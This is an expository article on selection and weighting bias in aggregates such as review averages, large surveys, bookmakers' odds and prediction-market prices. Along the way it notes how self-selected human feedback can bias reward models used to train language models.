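# When aggregated signals reflect participation and commitment rather than belief

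## How participation and commitment enter an aggregate

An aggregate combines many people's inputs into a single number or ranking. Betting odds, market prices, opinion polls, star ratings and lists of popular posts are all aggregates. An aggregate includes only the inputs of those who took part, and it often gives some inputs more weight than others, so the common practice of reading it as a summary of what some group believes or wants can mislead.

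Readers want a restaurant's average rating on a review site to measure how much its diners liked their meals. Suppose that 1,000 people ate there last year, and that 900 of them would give it four stars and the other 100 would give it one. The average over all diners is 3.7. But writing a review takes a few minutes, and angry people are more willing to take the time. Say 3% of the contented diners and 30% of the unhappy ones post a review. The site then shows 27 four-star reviews and 30 one-star reviews, for an average of 2.4, even though every reviewer was honest and the site calculated the average correctly.

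Commitment is whatever a participant puts in, such as money staked, votes cast, clicks, ratings or time. Here it is the minutes diners spent writing. A person's weight is how much their input counts in the aggregate, which here is one for each diner who posted and zero for the 943 who did not. The inputs can be beliefs or preferences. A belief is what a person takes to be true, and events can prove it wrong, as when a diner expects the kitchen to pass its next hygiene inspection and it fails. A preference is what a person wants or likes, such as a soup they enjoyed, and events can't prove it wrong.

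Pooled judgements also shape language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes as widely adopted. People compare or score a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

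### The weighting identity

Take a population of N people. Person i has a value xᵢ (a belief, a rating, a vote) and a weight wᵢ, which is zero for anyone who stays out. The aggregate is the weighted mean:

A = Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ

The plain population mean, x̄, counts everybody once. To compare the two, divide the top and bottom of A by N, so that A becomes the mean of the products wᵢxᵢ divided by the mean weight w̄. The covariance of weight and value is by definition the mean of those products minus w̄x̄. Substituting one into the other gives:

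A − x̄ = Cov(w, x) / w̄

The left-hand side is the selection gap, which is the participants' average, weighted by commitment, minus the average of the population they supposedly represent. For the restaurant, the covariance is −0.073 and the mean weight is 0.057, so the gap is −1.28 stars. This lowers the population average of 3.7 to the 2.42 shown on the site.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng built a theory of data quality on this identity. The identity is exact and needs no assumption about probability or about why people respond, as Meng stresses in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018). *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) derives the same expression for a betting market, on the simplifying assumption that the price is the average belief weighted by money. In both settings, the gap is zero as long as weight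 and value are uncorrelated, even if people take part at very different rates or stake very different sums.

When the target is a fact, call it T, the population may be wrong as well, and the aggregate's error has two parts:

A − T = (x̄ − T) + Cov(w, x) / w̄

Suppose a hundred people estimate the share of the vote that a ballot measure will win. Ninety of them believe it will be 0.40 and stake 1 unit each, while the other ten believe it will be 0.70 and stake 20 units each. The simple mean of their estimates is 0.43. The mean weighted by stake is (90 × 0.40 + 200 × 0.70) / 290, or 0.607, which is 0.177 higher. The weighted mean is more accurate only if the measure's actual share is closer to 0.607 than to 0.43.

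| True share | Population's own error | Shift from the weights | Error of the aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.170 | +0.177 | +0.007 |
| 0.40 | +0.030 | +0.177 | +0.207 |

The weights improve the estimate if the measure wins more than about 52%, which is halfway between the two means, and make it worse if the measure wins less. At 60%, the ten heavy bettors have removed almost all of the error. At 40%, they have turned a good estimate into a bad one.

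The case for weighting by money assumes that people who commit more tend to know more, or at least to err in the direction that offsets everyone else's mistake. This is sometimes true. Crane and Strumpf prove the limiting case, in which every trader holds the correct belief, so the price is correct whoever takes part and however much each one stakes. They also present evidence that Kalshi's presidential prices in 2024 beat the poll-based forecasts, even though the exchange's traders looked little like the electorate. But the ten heavy bettors might equally be rich, reckless or fond of the measure, and the formula would weight them in the same way.

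### Three routes to a larger weight

A person's weight is the product of whether they take part (one or zero), how many inputs they supply, and how much each input counts. The restaurant's problem came entirely from who took part. In the ballot example, all hundred people took part once, and the whole gap came from the size of their stakes, so full participation does not guarantee representativeness. The number of inputs matters when people can take part more than once. A fan can vote in an online poll every morning, and on Kalshi, by Crane and Strumpf's count, traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume.

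An operator can see the number and size of inputs in its own records and can limit both. For example, a site can allow one review per account, and an exchange can cap stakes. Non-participation is harder to correct because the answers of people who stay silent are missing from the records. Meng shows formally that estimating the correlation between responding and the answer requires an outside source, because everyone in the data responded.

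Equalising one factor does not always narrow the gap. Suppose young people are half as likely as older people to take part in a poll, but those who do take part cast twice as many votes. The two groups then carry equal weight per head. Limiting each participant to one vote would give a young person, on average, half the weight of an older one. The gap depends on the covariance between the value and the product of all the factors.

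### Why more participants do not remove the error

Suppose the restaurant's review site runs a campaign that doubles the number of reviews. If 6% of the contented diners and 60% of the unhappy ones now post, there are 54 four-star reviews and 60 one-star reviews. The average is still 2.42 because the covariance and the mean weight have both doubled, so their ratio is the same. The extra reviews reduce the random error, which comes from which particular diners happened to post, but they do not change the selection gap.

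Meng's version of the identity separates the influences. When each person is either in the data or out of it, weights are one or zero, and the error of the sample average becomes:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the values across the population. ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the population between a member's value and whether that member is in the data. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, at roughly one over the square root of the population size, but self-selection does not constrain it this way.

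Even very small values of ρ greatly reduce accuracy. Meng compared the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey, with the results of the 2016 US presidential election and estimated ρ at about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump. A ρ of that size would arise in an evenly split electorate if 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else answered pollsters, a difference few people would notice. Trump's share among those who answered would then be 47.5%, which is 2.5 points too low. With 1% of eligible voters responding, the sample would contain about 2.3 million people, but its average would be only as accurate as that of a random sample of about 400. The conventional margin of error is under a tenth of a percentage point for 2.3 million responses and about five points for 400.

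For a fixed ρ, the error, measured in standard errors of a random sample, grows with the square root of the population size. Meng calls this the law of large populations. The election survey fits this law, since Trump's actual share tended to fall further outside the usual confidence interval in states with more voters. Meng warns, "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Size does help when the data approach a complete count. With the same ρ, a 1% survey with a 60% response rate would have about 26 times the error of a file covering 80% of the population. But with half the population covered and a ρ of 0.05, answers from 115 million of the 230 million eligible American voters estimate the average no more accurately than a random sample of 400.

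Covid vaccination provided a large test, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting doses while several surveys asked people whether they had received one. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared three of those surveys with the official count for May 2021.

| Survey | Typical size | Overestimate of first-dose uptake | Range if the CDC count is off by 5% |
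|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points | 14–20 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points | 11–17 |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points | 1–7 |

The largest survey put vaccine uptake at 70% when the CDC's figure was 53%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox Harvard researchers say* (2021). Bradley and colleagues calculated that the survey's effective sample size in April 2021 was less than 10, meaning that a random sample of that size would have the same expected squared error. The survey recruited Facebook users and under-represented people without a college degree, who were less often vaccinated, by nearly 20 points. Reweighting the answers by known characteristics helps only partly. The Census Bureau adjusted its survey for education and race and still overestimated uptake by more than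 ten points.

A small sample does not guarantee accuracy either. Bradley and colleagues checked three more surveys of small to medium size, and two of them missed the benchmark. The Axios–Ipsos poll stood out for its careful recruitment. It contacted people by post from a list of addresses and provided tablets and internet access to those who lacked them.

In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the Facebook survey, accept the overestimate but dispute the conclusion drawn from it. They argue that the survey was built to detect changes over time and differences between places, and that a constant bias cancels out of both. By early May, the survey's ranking of the states by vaccination rate had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the CDC's. Even in late March, when the agreement was close to its worst, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank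 the states as well. They also point out that the calculated ρ includes the effect of any misreporting by respondents, so it does not measure only who answered.

Both objections are sound. The first follows from the identity, because the error cancels out of a comparison between two dates if Cov(w, x) / w̄ is the same on both. In this survey, however, the error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey overstated both the level of vaccination and how fast it was rising. An effective sample size of 10 therefore describes the national estimate fairly well, but not the state rankings.

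The same thing happens with ratings of AI answers. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) drew samples from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users graded every response from a language model. They made rejected responses about twice as likely to be sampled as the others. The resulting estimates of average satisfaction were wrong, and larger samples did not correct them. As the samples grew, the 95% confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong number and contained the true average much less than 95% of the time. The selection was artificial, but complaints and flags plausibly select real conversations for human review in a similar way.

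### Facts and preferences as targets

Some forecasts are about facts that exist independently of people's opinions, such as a vote count, a vaccination record or the date of an event. For these forecasts, the aggregate doesn't need to match the population's average opinion. Unequal weights may make the forecast more or less accurate, and checking enough forecasts against their outcomes will show which.

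The same ballot numbers could instead represent preferences. A hundred residents state what fraction of a town's spare budget they would like to spend on parks. Ninety say 0.40 and put in one unit of effort each, for example by signing a petition, while ten say 0.70 and put in twenty units each. If the target T is the residents' average wish, it is 0.43 by definition, so x̄ − T is zero. The population then has no error for the weights to offset, and the whole 0.177 that weighting by effort adds to the average is a mistake that no later event will reveal.

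Giving more weight to people who want something more strongly is defensible, but it changes the target to an average weighted by intensity. Effort is a poor measure of intensity, because a resident who puts in twenty times as much effort may care twenty times as much, or may be retired and have more free time. The error in an aggregate is defined only once someone has stated the population and the rule for counting it.

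The vaccine surveys contain both kinds of question. On uptake, the CDC's count showed which survey was closest. On willingness to be vaccinated, the Facebook survey's state estimates in late March 2021 were on average 8.5 points below the Census Bureau's, and in some states the two were 16 points apart, but there is no record of willingness to check them against. A better sample would help, but it would still only provide more answers to the same sort of question. Bradley and colleagues warn against assuming that a survey known to be wrong on one question is right on those that nobody can check.

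Human feedback for language models is mostly not checked against any outside fact. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, object that such feedback commonly comes from self-selected people, and that the resulting biases do not fade as the data grow. Some feedback does concern facts. A rater who marks a sum as wrong, for example, expresses a belief that can be tested with a calculator. But a rater who picks the warmer of two correct replies expresses a preference, and only the preferences of the people who were not asked could show that the pooled choice is unrepresentative.

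## Bookmakers' odds and the balanced book

In pool betting, also called pari-mutuel betting, the odds are calculated from the amounts staked on each outcome. The operator collects all the stakes, keeps an advertised fraction, and divides the rest among those who backed the winner, in proportion to their stakes. *The Book Balancing Myth* (Whelan, 2026), a set of lecture slides by an economist at University College Dublin, gives a tennis example. Bettors stake 800 on Aryna Sabalenka and 200 on Emma Raducanu, and the operator pays out 950. Each unit staked on Sabalenka returns 950/800, or 1.1875, if she wins, and each unit staked on Raducanu returns 950/200, or 4.75, if she wins. These figures are decimal odds, the total returned per unit staked, including the stake itself.

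The reciprocal of decimal odds is roughly a probability. Here the reciprocals are 0.842 and 0.211, which add up to more than one because of the operator's cut. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.80 and 0.20, the two players' shares of the money. In the weighting identity, x is 1 for a person who backs Sabalenka and 0 for a person who backs Raducanu, w is the stake, and the pool's odds give the weighted mean. The odds would be the same if one fan staked 800 and two hundred sceptics staked 1 each, or if eight hundred fans staked 1 each and one sceptic staked 200, and in neither case does anyone have to believe that Sabalenka's chance is 80%.

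Bookmakers quote fixed odds instead, so a bettor who accepts 4.75 is paid at 4.75 whatever later bettors do. In Whelan's account, a bookmaker estimates the probability p that a bet will win, chooses a profit margin m, and sets the odds at (1 − m)/p. A bookmaker who gives Sabalenka an 80% chance and wants a 5% margin would quote 0.95/0.80 = 1.1875 on her and 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 on her opponent. These are exactly the pool's odds, so someone who sees only the odds can't tell whether they came from the bettors' money or from one firm's judgement.

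### The balanced-book account

In the usual description of bookmaking, fixed odds work like a slower version of the pool. When money piles up on Sabalenka, the bookmaker cuts her odds and raises Raducanu's until new bets make the payout the same whichever player wins. The payouts never match exactly, because earlier customers keep the odds they took. But a bookmaker who gets close earns a commission without risk and doesn't need to know anything about tennis.

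Whelan found this description in Google's AI summary, on Wikipedia and in academic papers going back to 1967. If it is right, odds are an average of bettors' opinions weighted by stake. Testing it requires data on both odds and stakes, and bookmakers seldom publish the stakes.

Levitt (2002), in *How Do Markets Function*, a working paper later published in a journal in 2004, avoided the problem by using records from a contest. An online sportsbook charged 285 people $250 each to pick five National Football League (NFL) games a week against the point spread, the usual way to bet on American football. Over the 2001–02 season, they made 19,770 picks on 242 games. If the spread makes the home team a 3-point favourite, a bet on that team wins only if it wins by more than 3 points, or "covers". A bettor on either side risks 110 to win 100, and the bookmaker adjusts the spread rather than the odds.

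If the sportsbook had been balancing its books, each team should have drawn about half the picks. The more popular team drew between 50% and 55% of the picks in only 20% of games. If contestants had picked by tossing a coin, nearly two-thirds of games would have had a split that even. In the median game, almost two-thirds of the picks went to one team, and in almost one game in ten, more than 80% did.

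Much of this was predictable. Favourites drew 60.6% of all picks, and visiting favourites drew 68.2% of the picks in their games. A sportsbook that wanted to even out the betting could have moved the spread further against visiting favourites every week. Yet picks on visiting favourites already won only 47.8% of the time, compared with 57.7% for picks on home underdogs. One season is a small sample, so Levitt also checked 21 seasons, in which visiting favourites covered the spread in 46.7% of 1,483 games and favourites as a whole in 48.2% of 4,793.

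### Why a lopsided book can pay better

Levitt's explanation is that bookmakers know bettors like favourites and make them pay for it, by setting the spread slightly too wide. Let f be the share of the money on the favourite, p the probability that the favourite covers, and v the commission on losing bets, which is 0.10 when bettors risk 110 to win 100. The favourite's backers lose with probability 1 − p and the underdog's backers lose with probability p, so the expected share of the money that loses is:

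L = f(1 − p) + (1 − f)p = f + p − 2pf

The bookmaker collects 1 + v on each losing unit and pays out 1 on each winning unit. The expected profit per unit bet is therefore:

(1 + v)L − (1 − L) = (2 + v)(f + p − 2pf) − 1

With a balanced book, f is 0.5, so L is 0.5 whatever p is, and the profit is v/2, or 5%. The profit is also 5% if p is 0.5, however lopsided the betting. To earn more, the bookmaker needs most of the money on the side less likely to win. With f = 0.63 and p = 0.48, L is 0.5052, and the profit is 2.1 × 0.5052 − 1, or 6.1%. Levitt puts the standard deviation of that profit at 2.5 percentage points over a season of about 250 games, so the bookmaker would lose money less than once in a hundred seasons.

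The distortion has a limit. A bettor who risks 110 to win 100 breaks even by winning 52.4% of the time, so if favourites covered in fewer than 47.6% of games, anyone could profit by backing every underdog. In the long run, favourites covered in 48.2% of games, just above that threshold, but visiting favourites fell below it, and betting against all of them would have earned a small profit over the two decades.

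The lopsided picks are better established than the extra profit. The 6.1% holds only if the contestants, as a group, had no skill in choosing which favourites to back. In that case they should have won 49.45% of their picks, but they won 50.1%. If those picks had been real bets, the bookmaker would have made 0.499 × 110 − 0.501 × 100, or 4.8 per 100, slightly less than a balanced book earns. Levitt could not rule out that the difference was luck.

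The bigger difficulty is that the data record picks rather than money wagered. Every pick counted the same, the prizes depended on the season's total, and contestants had some reason to choose unpopular teams to stand out. Levitt concedes that the conclusions may be wrong if a few people with large bankrolls systematically bet against the crowd. In that case, the money bet on each side could be equal even if most of the picks favored one team.

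### Tests on real bets

*Prices, Point Spreads and Profits* (Humphreys, 2010) uses real bets from four online sportsbooks on the NFL seasons of 2005 to 2008. With a 10% commission, a book makes money on either result if the favourite's share of the money is between 47.6% and 52.4%. Only 7% to 11% of games fell in that range, depending on the season. But the data again count bets rather than dollars, so Humphreys had to assume that the average bet was the same size on both sides. Simulated profits at the closing spread were between 3.7 and 7.7 per 100 staked, compared with 5 for a balanced book, so unbalanced books earned more than balanced ones in some seasons and less in others. The spreads were mostly unbiased predictors of the score, which would be unlikely if bookmakers shaded them heavily.

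A study of college football may reconcile the two findings. Paul and Weinbach (2009), in *Sportsbook Behavior in the NCAA Football Betting Market*, found that sportsbooks did not balance their books, but they exploited bettors only where their tastes were obvious, as with visiting favourites and the largest spreads. In other games, each side won half the time, even when most bets were on one side.

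The best evidence on actual money comes from the records of six illegal New York-area bookmakers, which Strumpf (2003) analysed in *Illegal Sports Bookmakers*. The Brooklyn district attorney's office seized most of these records between 1995 and 2000. The largest bookmaker took nearly $200 million in bets a year and often won or lost $100,000 in a day. It could have reduced its risk by "laying off", which means betting with another bookmaker against its own position, but it never did. It also made little use of its prices to reduce risk. When it stood to lose $25,000 if a team won, it raised the price of betting on that team by less than half a cent on the dollar.

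These bookmakers charged loyal fans more. A small operation moved the spread about one point against New York teams, and the largest worked out which customers always backed the Yankees and quoted them worse prices. Strumpf estimates that these customers were willing to pay an extra 4.2 cents per dollar bet. The personalised prices added only about 0.3 percentage points to revenue per bet, on top of a baseball commission of two to three percent.

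One gap remains in Strumpf's case. All the operations kept their prices close to those in Las Vegas, where prices moved with the betting. A Brooklyn bookmaker could ignore his own customers' money and still quote a price that other people's money had shaped. (The records also come only from bookmakers who got caught, though Strumpf notes that their practices match the accounts of some who didn't.)

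Soccer is a cleaner case. Bettors can usually wager on whether a match will have more or fewer than 2.5 goals, and few people enjoy rooting against goals. Whelan reports that Flepp, Nüesch and Franck (2016), using data from a German bookmaker, found about 80% of the money on "over". A bookmaker trying to balance its book would have cut the odds on "over" until the money was more evenly split. This one didn't, and the two bets had the same average return, so it was neither balancing its book nor exploiting bettors' preference for "over", which it could hardly have missed.

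More recent evidence also suggests that sportsbooks rarely balance their books. DraftKings, the second-largest American sportsbook, has begun publishing how its customers' money is split between the sides of a bet. In *The Balanced Book Myth*, Whelan combined those figures with the odds and found that the books were almost never balanced. Jay Kornegay, who long ran a large Las Vegas sportsbook, called the balanced game "a little urban legend". In New York State, where sportsbooks must report their takings, the margins of the three biggest varied widely from week to week over the year that Whelan examined, and BetMGM lost money in one week of October 2024. A firm with riskless books would not have losing weeks, but a firm that made some effort to limit risk could still have uneven margins.

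### The case for partial balancing

Some bookmakers do try to balance their books. The smaller operations in Strumpf's records laid off some of their bets, presumably because a bad weekend could hurt them more. One did so roughly every other day. Among legal firms, *New Entry and Strategic Group Emergence in the soccer betting market* contrasts SBOBet, an online bookmaker that accepts large bets from skilled customers and moves its odds as money arrives, with Ladbrokes, a British chain of betting shops. Over the 2012–13 season in six European leagues, SBOBet changed its odds more often, and its odds forecast results better. Its changes predicted later changes at Ladbrokes, but not the other way round.

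The paper's explanation is that firms like Ladbrokes refuse or restrict customers who seem to know too much, so those customers bet with firms like SBOBet instead. Ladbrokes then gains some of their information by following SBOBet's odds. Weighting by money apparently improved the forecast here because the heaviest bettors were well informed. However, the study compares odds rather than stakes, so it does not show how close SBOBet's books were to balanced.

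Another argument for partial balancing starts from the favourite-longshot bias, the tendency of bets on outsiders to lose more on average than bets on favourites. In *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market*, Whelan (2023) documents this bias in 56,004 professional tennis matches and offers a model in which cautious bookmakers produce it.

Suppose Sabalenka's true chance of winning the tennis match is 80%. Potential bettors' beliefs are spread evenly between 70% and 90%, so they are right on average, and each stakes either the same amount or nothing. At odds of 1.1875 on Sabalenka, only those who put her chance above 84.2% want to back her. At odds of 4.75 on Raducanu, those who put Sabalenka's chance below 78.9% want to back Raducanu. The bookmaker's margin moves both thresholds away from 80%, but it moves the favourite's further. About 29% of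 potential bettors back the favourite, a little under 45% back the outsider, and the rest don't bet.

Of every 100 staked, 39 is then on Sabalenka and 61 on Raducanu. The bookmaker makes 53 if Sabalenka wins and loses 188 if Raducanu does. The average profit is 5, but a cautious firm will want to cut the outsider's odds and raise the favourite's. To balance the book completely with these bettors and still average a profit of 5, it would have to quote about 1.27 on Sabalenka and 3.80 on Raducanu. Bets on Raducanu would then lose 24% on average, while bets on Sabalenka would gain about 1%. The odds would imply a 75% chance for Sabalenka, although her true chance and the average belief are both 80%. A bookmaker who accepts some risk would quote odds between the original and balanced ones.

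Caution can explain the bias, but a bookmaker with no fear of risk can also produce it if customers don't shop around much. Whelan, in *The Economics of How Bookmakers Set Odds*, imagines a game in which the Buffalo Bills have a 70% chance of beating the Miami Dolphins, and bettors' estimates of that chance range from 60% to 80%. The keenest Bills backer thinks their chance is 80% and would accept odds as low as 1.25, when fair odds are 1.43. The keenest Dolphins backer thinks their chance is 40% and would accept 2.50, when fair odds are 3.33. With the same ten points of optimism, a bettor will accept odds that lose an average of 12.5% on the favourite and 25% on the outsider.

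In this model, the most profitable odds are the geometric mean of the fair odds and the lowest odds that the keenest backer would take. For this game, that gives 1.34 on the Bills and 2.89 on the Dolphins, so Bills backers lose about 6% on average and Dolphins backers about 13%. Hegarty and Whelan (2026), in *Market structure and prices in online betting markets*, tested this explanation on more than 150,000 soccer matches and concluded that it fits the odds. The bias is weak evidence for balancing because firms that ignore the balance of their books would also produce it.

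### The Brexit odds

Before the United Kingdom's June 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, British bookmakers made Remain a strong favourite even though the polls were close. Ladbrokes offered 1/4 on Remain and 3/1 on Leave the day before the vote, according to WGBH's *Britain's Bookies Odds Are U.K. Will Stay in E.U* (2016). British odds give the winnings per unit staked, and adding the returned stake gives decimal odds of 1.25 and 4.00. Their reciprocals are 0.80 and 0.25, and dividing 0.80 by the sum of the two gives Remain the 76% chance that Ladbrokes quoted.

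A popular explanation at the time was that the odds followed the amount of money bet on each side. The Conversation's *Betting on Brexit stakes high but the big money backs Remain* made this argument before the vote, and added that the people placing the largest bets would understand the referendum well. The argument claims both that most of the money backed Remain while most of the individual bets backed Leave, and that this is why Remain was the favourite.

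The first part is true of the bookmakers that released both figures. Business Insider's *The betting markets show just a 24% chance of a Brexit* reported that in the last days of the campaign, 66% of the money at William Hill was on Remain and 69% of the individual bets were on Leave. An earlier count in City A.M.'s *EU referendum odds* was similar, with 72% of the money on Remain and 63% of the bets on Leave. In both counts, the average Remain bet was a little over four times as large as the average Leave bet. On polling day, Ladbrokes said that most of its bets were for Leave and most of its money was for Remain, according to IBTimes UK's *EU referendum*.

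One report, Feore's *#VoteLeave*, instead described Remain as both the more popular bet and the one with more money, citing figures from Oddschecker, a site that compares odds. It reported that just over 80% of the money was on Remain and that the average Remain stake, £299, was five times the average Leave stake. If both figures describe the same bets, only about 44% of the bets were on Remain. Remain would have needed more than 83% of the money to have a majority of the bets. The article used figures from both a single day and a whole week of betting, which may explain the mismatch.

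With stakes this unequal, a few customers could bet more money than a large number of others combined. SBC News' *UK bookmakers EU referendum breaks political betting records* (2016) mentions a William Hill customer in Yorkshire who put £100,000 on Remain. By Oddschecker's averages, that bet was worth nearly 1,700 typical bets on Leave.

It is harder to establish whether the money set the odds. In a balanced book, the share of money on Remain is close to the probability that the odds imply, and the reported figures are enough for a rough comparison of the two.

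| Bookmaker and period | Money on Remain | Chance of Remain implied by the odds |
|---|---|---|
| William Hill, whole campaign | 66% | about 75% |
| Ladbrokes, one day in the final week | 75% | 76% |
| Ladbrokes, polling day and the night before | 85% | 83% |

City A.M.'s *EU referendum* gives the Ladbrokes stakes for the single day. At odds of 1.25 for Remain and 4.00 for Leave, the firm would have paid out about £94 per £100 staked if Remain won and £100 if Leave won, which is nearly equal. At the same odds, William Hill would have paid out £82.50 or £136 per £100 of its overall stakes. Those amounts are far from equal, but its customers had been betting for months at other odds, so its real exposure is unknown.

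Bookmakers said that bets moved their odds. A trader at Paddy Power told IBTimes UK that the firm had "no choice" but to cut Remain from 1/3 to 1/12 after a steady stream of bets. But the political betting chief at Ladbrokes connected that morning's surge with hopes of good polling news, which could have changed a bookmaker's own estimate as easily as a customer's. Bookmakers also had to keep their odds close to those on the Betfair exchange, where customers bet against one another and Remain stood at 74% the day before the vote. Otherwise, people could have profited by backing Remain with one and Leave with the other. The reports fit the weight-of-money explanation but don't prove it.

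Leave won with 51.9% of the vote, but that does not show that the bookmakers should have counted bets instead of pounds. At 3/1, a bet on Leave was good value to anyone who put its chance of winning above 25%, so William Hill's 69% could have consisted largely of people who expected Remain to win. The result also does not show that the odds were wrong, since events with a 24% chance happen about one time in four. Judging the bookmakers' method would take many such votes.

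### Reading a set of odds

Odds of 1.1875 on Sabalenka and 4.75 on Raducanu thus mean different things depending on who quotes them. In a betting pool, they mean that 80% of the money is on Sabalenka. From a bookmaker that welcomes large bets and moves its odds in response, they are closer to an average of bettors' opinions, weighted by the money they stake. From a typical retail bookmaker, they are mainly the firm's own estimate, perhaps partly copied from a competitor, plus a margin. Because that margin is usually larger on the outsider, Sabalenka's chance is probably somewhat better than the 80% the odds imply.

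A retail bookmaker may also have shaded its estimate to suit its customers' tastes, and a reader can't infer the direction from a team's popularity alone. Bettors got worse odds on the favourites in Levitt's study and on the Yankees in Strumpf's. But in *Sentimental Preferences and the Organizational Regime of Betting Markets*, Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch (2011) found that bookmakers gave better odds on the more popular clubs in more than 16,000 English soccer matches, especially at weekends, when more casual fans bet. They attribute this to competition, because good odds on a popular club bring in business when customers can easily go elsewhere.

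## What a prediction-market price averages

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a "yes" contract costs 70 cents, a "no" contract, which pays a dollar if the event doesn't happen, costs 30 cents, because the two together always pay one dollar. For each pair, the exchange collects 70 cents from one trader and 30 cents from another, and later gives the dollar to whichever trader was right. The price settles where traders want equal numbers of the two contracts.

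The only beliefs in a prediction market are those of its traders, who disagree with one another and stake very different sums. People commonly read a price of 70 cents as the market's belief that the event has a 70% chance. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) gave the first formal account of what can be inferred from the price about traders' beliefs, which is less than most people had assumed.

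### Traders who stake everything

Manski assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average winnings, and that each has a fixed budget unrelated to her beliefs. At a price of 0.70, a trader who thinks the event has a 75% chance expects a dollar spent on "yes" to return 0.75/0.70, or $1.07, and a dollar spent on "no" to return 0.25/0.30, or $0.83. She therefore puts her whole budget on "yes". A trader who is 99% sure does the same, and one who puts the chance at 69% spends everything on "no".

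Now give 100 such traders a dollar each, and let N be the number whose belief exceeds 0.70. They buy N/0.70 "yes" contracts, and the others buy (100 − N)/0.30 "no" contracts. The two quantities match only if N is 70, when each side holds 100 contracts. Writing π for the price and q for a trader's belief, the general rule is:

π = share of the money held by traders with q > π

With equal budgets, this is also the share of traders. A betting pool whose operator takes no cut follows the same rule.

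The price therefore depends on how much money is on each side of it, but not on how far traders' beliefs are from it. At a price of 0.70, the mean belief is lowest if the 30 buyers of "no" think the event is impossible and the 70 buyers of "yes" put its chance barely above 70%, which gives 0.30 × 0 + 0.70 × 0.70, or 0.49. It is highest if the 30 put the chance just below 70% and the 70 are certain the event will happen, which gives 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 1, or 0.91. The mean can lie anywhere between these limits, which for a price π are π² and 2π − π². The range is widest at a price of 0.50, from 0.25 to 0.75. At 0.95, it runs only from 0.90 to just under 1.

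Manski's 2004 working paper applies this to a contract that paid out if Saddam Hussein lost power in Iraq by June 2003. It traded at 0.75 in October 2002, so the traders' mean belief could have been as low as 0.56 or as high as 0.94. Traders may revise their beliefs after seeing the price, but this doesn't change the price as long as nobody's belief crosses it. If everyone moves halfway towards the price, for example, the same people still want to buy "yes", although the mean belief gets closer to the price.

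### Traders who hold something back

These limits are so far apart because a trader who is 71% sure bets as much as one who is certain. Most people would bet less when they see only a slight advantage. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, represent this caution with logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of a trader's wealth is worth the same to them and losing everything is intolerable. A trader with wealth y and belief q chooses the number of "yes" contracts, x, to maximise:

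q log(y + x(1 − π)) + (1 − q) log(y − xπ)

The first term covers the case in which the event happens and each contract gains 1 − π. The second covers the case in which it doesn't and each contract loses π. Setting the derivative to zero and solving for x gives:

x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π))

A negative x means buying "no". Bets now grow in proportion to wealth and to the distance between belief and price. Since the two sides must match, the x's add up to zero, which requires Σy(q − π) = 0, and so:

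π = Σyq / Σy

The price is the mean of traders' beliefs weighted by wealth, as in the weighting identity, so it equals their simple mean belief if wealth and belief are uncorrelated.

*Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (He and Treich, 2017) proves that logarithmic utility is the only kind that makes the price equal the mean belief for every distribution of beliefs, even if all traders are equally rich. When beliefs are symmetric around their mean, traders who are bolder than logarithmic utility implies push the price closer to 0.50 than the mean belief, and more cautious traders push it further away. These departures are usually small. In simulations by Wolfers and Zitzewitz with beliefs spread over ten percentage points, the price was typically within one percentage point of the mean belief. *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* (Gjerstad,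 2004) found differences of less than a cent for several hump-shaped distributions of belief and realistic levels of caution.

On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls found that 62% of the public thought he was more likely to win. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also looked for distributions of belief that fit both numbers. The mean belief was between 0.54 and 0.59 under every assumption they tried, including Manski's assumption that traders stake everything. But this calculation assumes that the traders' beliefs resembled the public's, which is doubtful because the traders chose to participate.

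Manski's working paper suggested that its assumptions might be a best case for reading beliefs from prices. Wolfers and Zitzewitz reply that those assumptions are the worst case. Their argument is stronger on the typical size of the gap between price and mean belief, because a mean of 0.49 or 0.91 at a price of 0.70 requires two separate camps, one of them completely certain. But in their own model the price is a mean of beliefs weighted by wealth, which can be far from the simple mean if rich and poor traders disagree.

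Willingness to take risks can matter as much as wealth. In an example from He and Treich, one trader puts the chance of an event at 10% and another puts it at 90%. Their utility functions make their bet sizes independent of wealth, but one trader is three times as risk-averse as the other. The price is 0.25 if the optimist is more risk-averse and 0.75 if the pessimist is, even though their beliefs are the same in both cases.

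### How betting redistributes wealth

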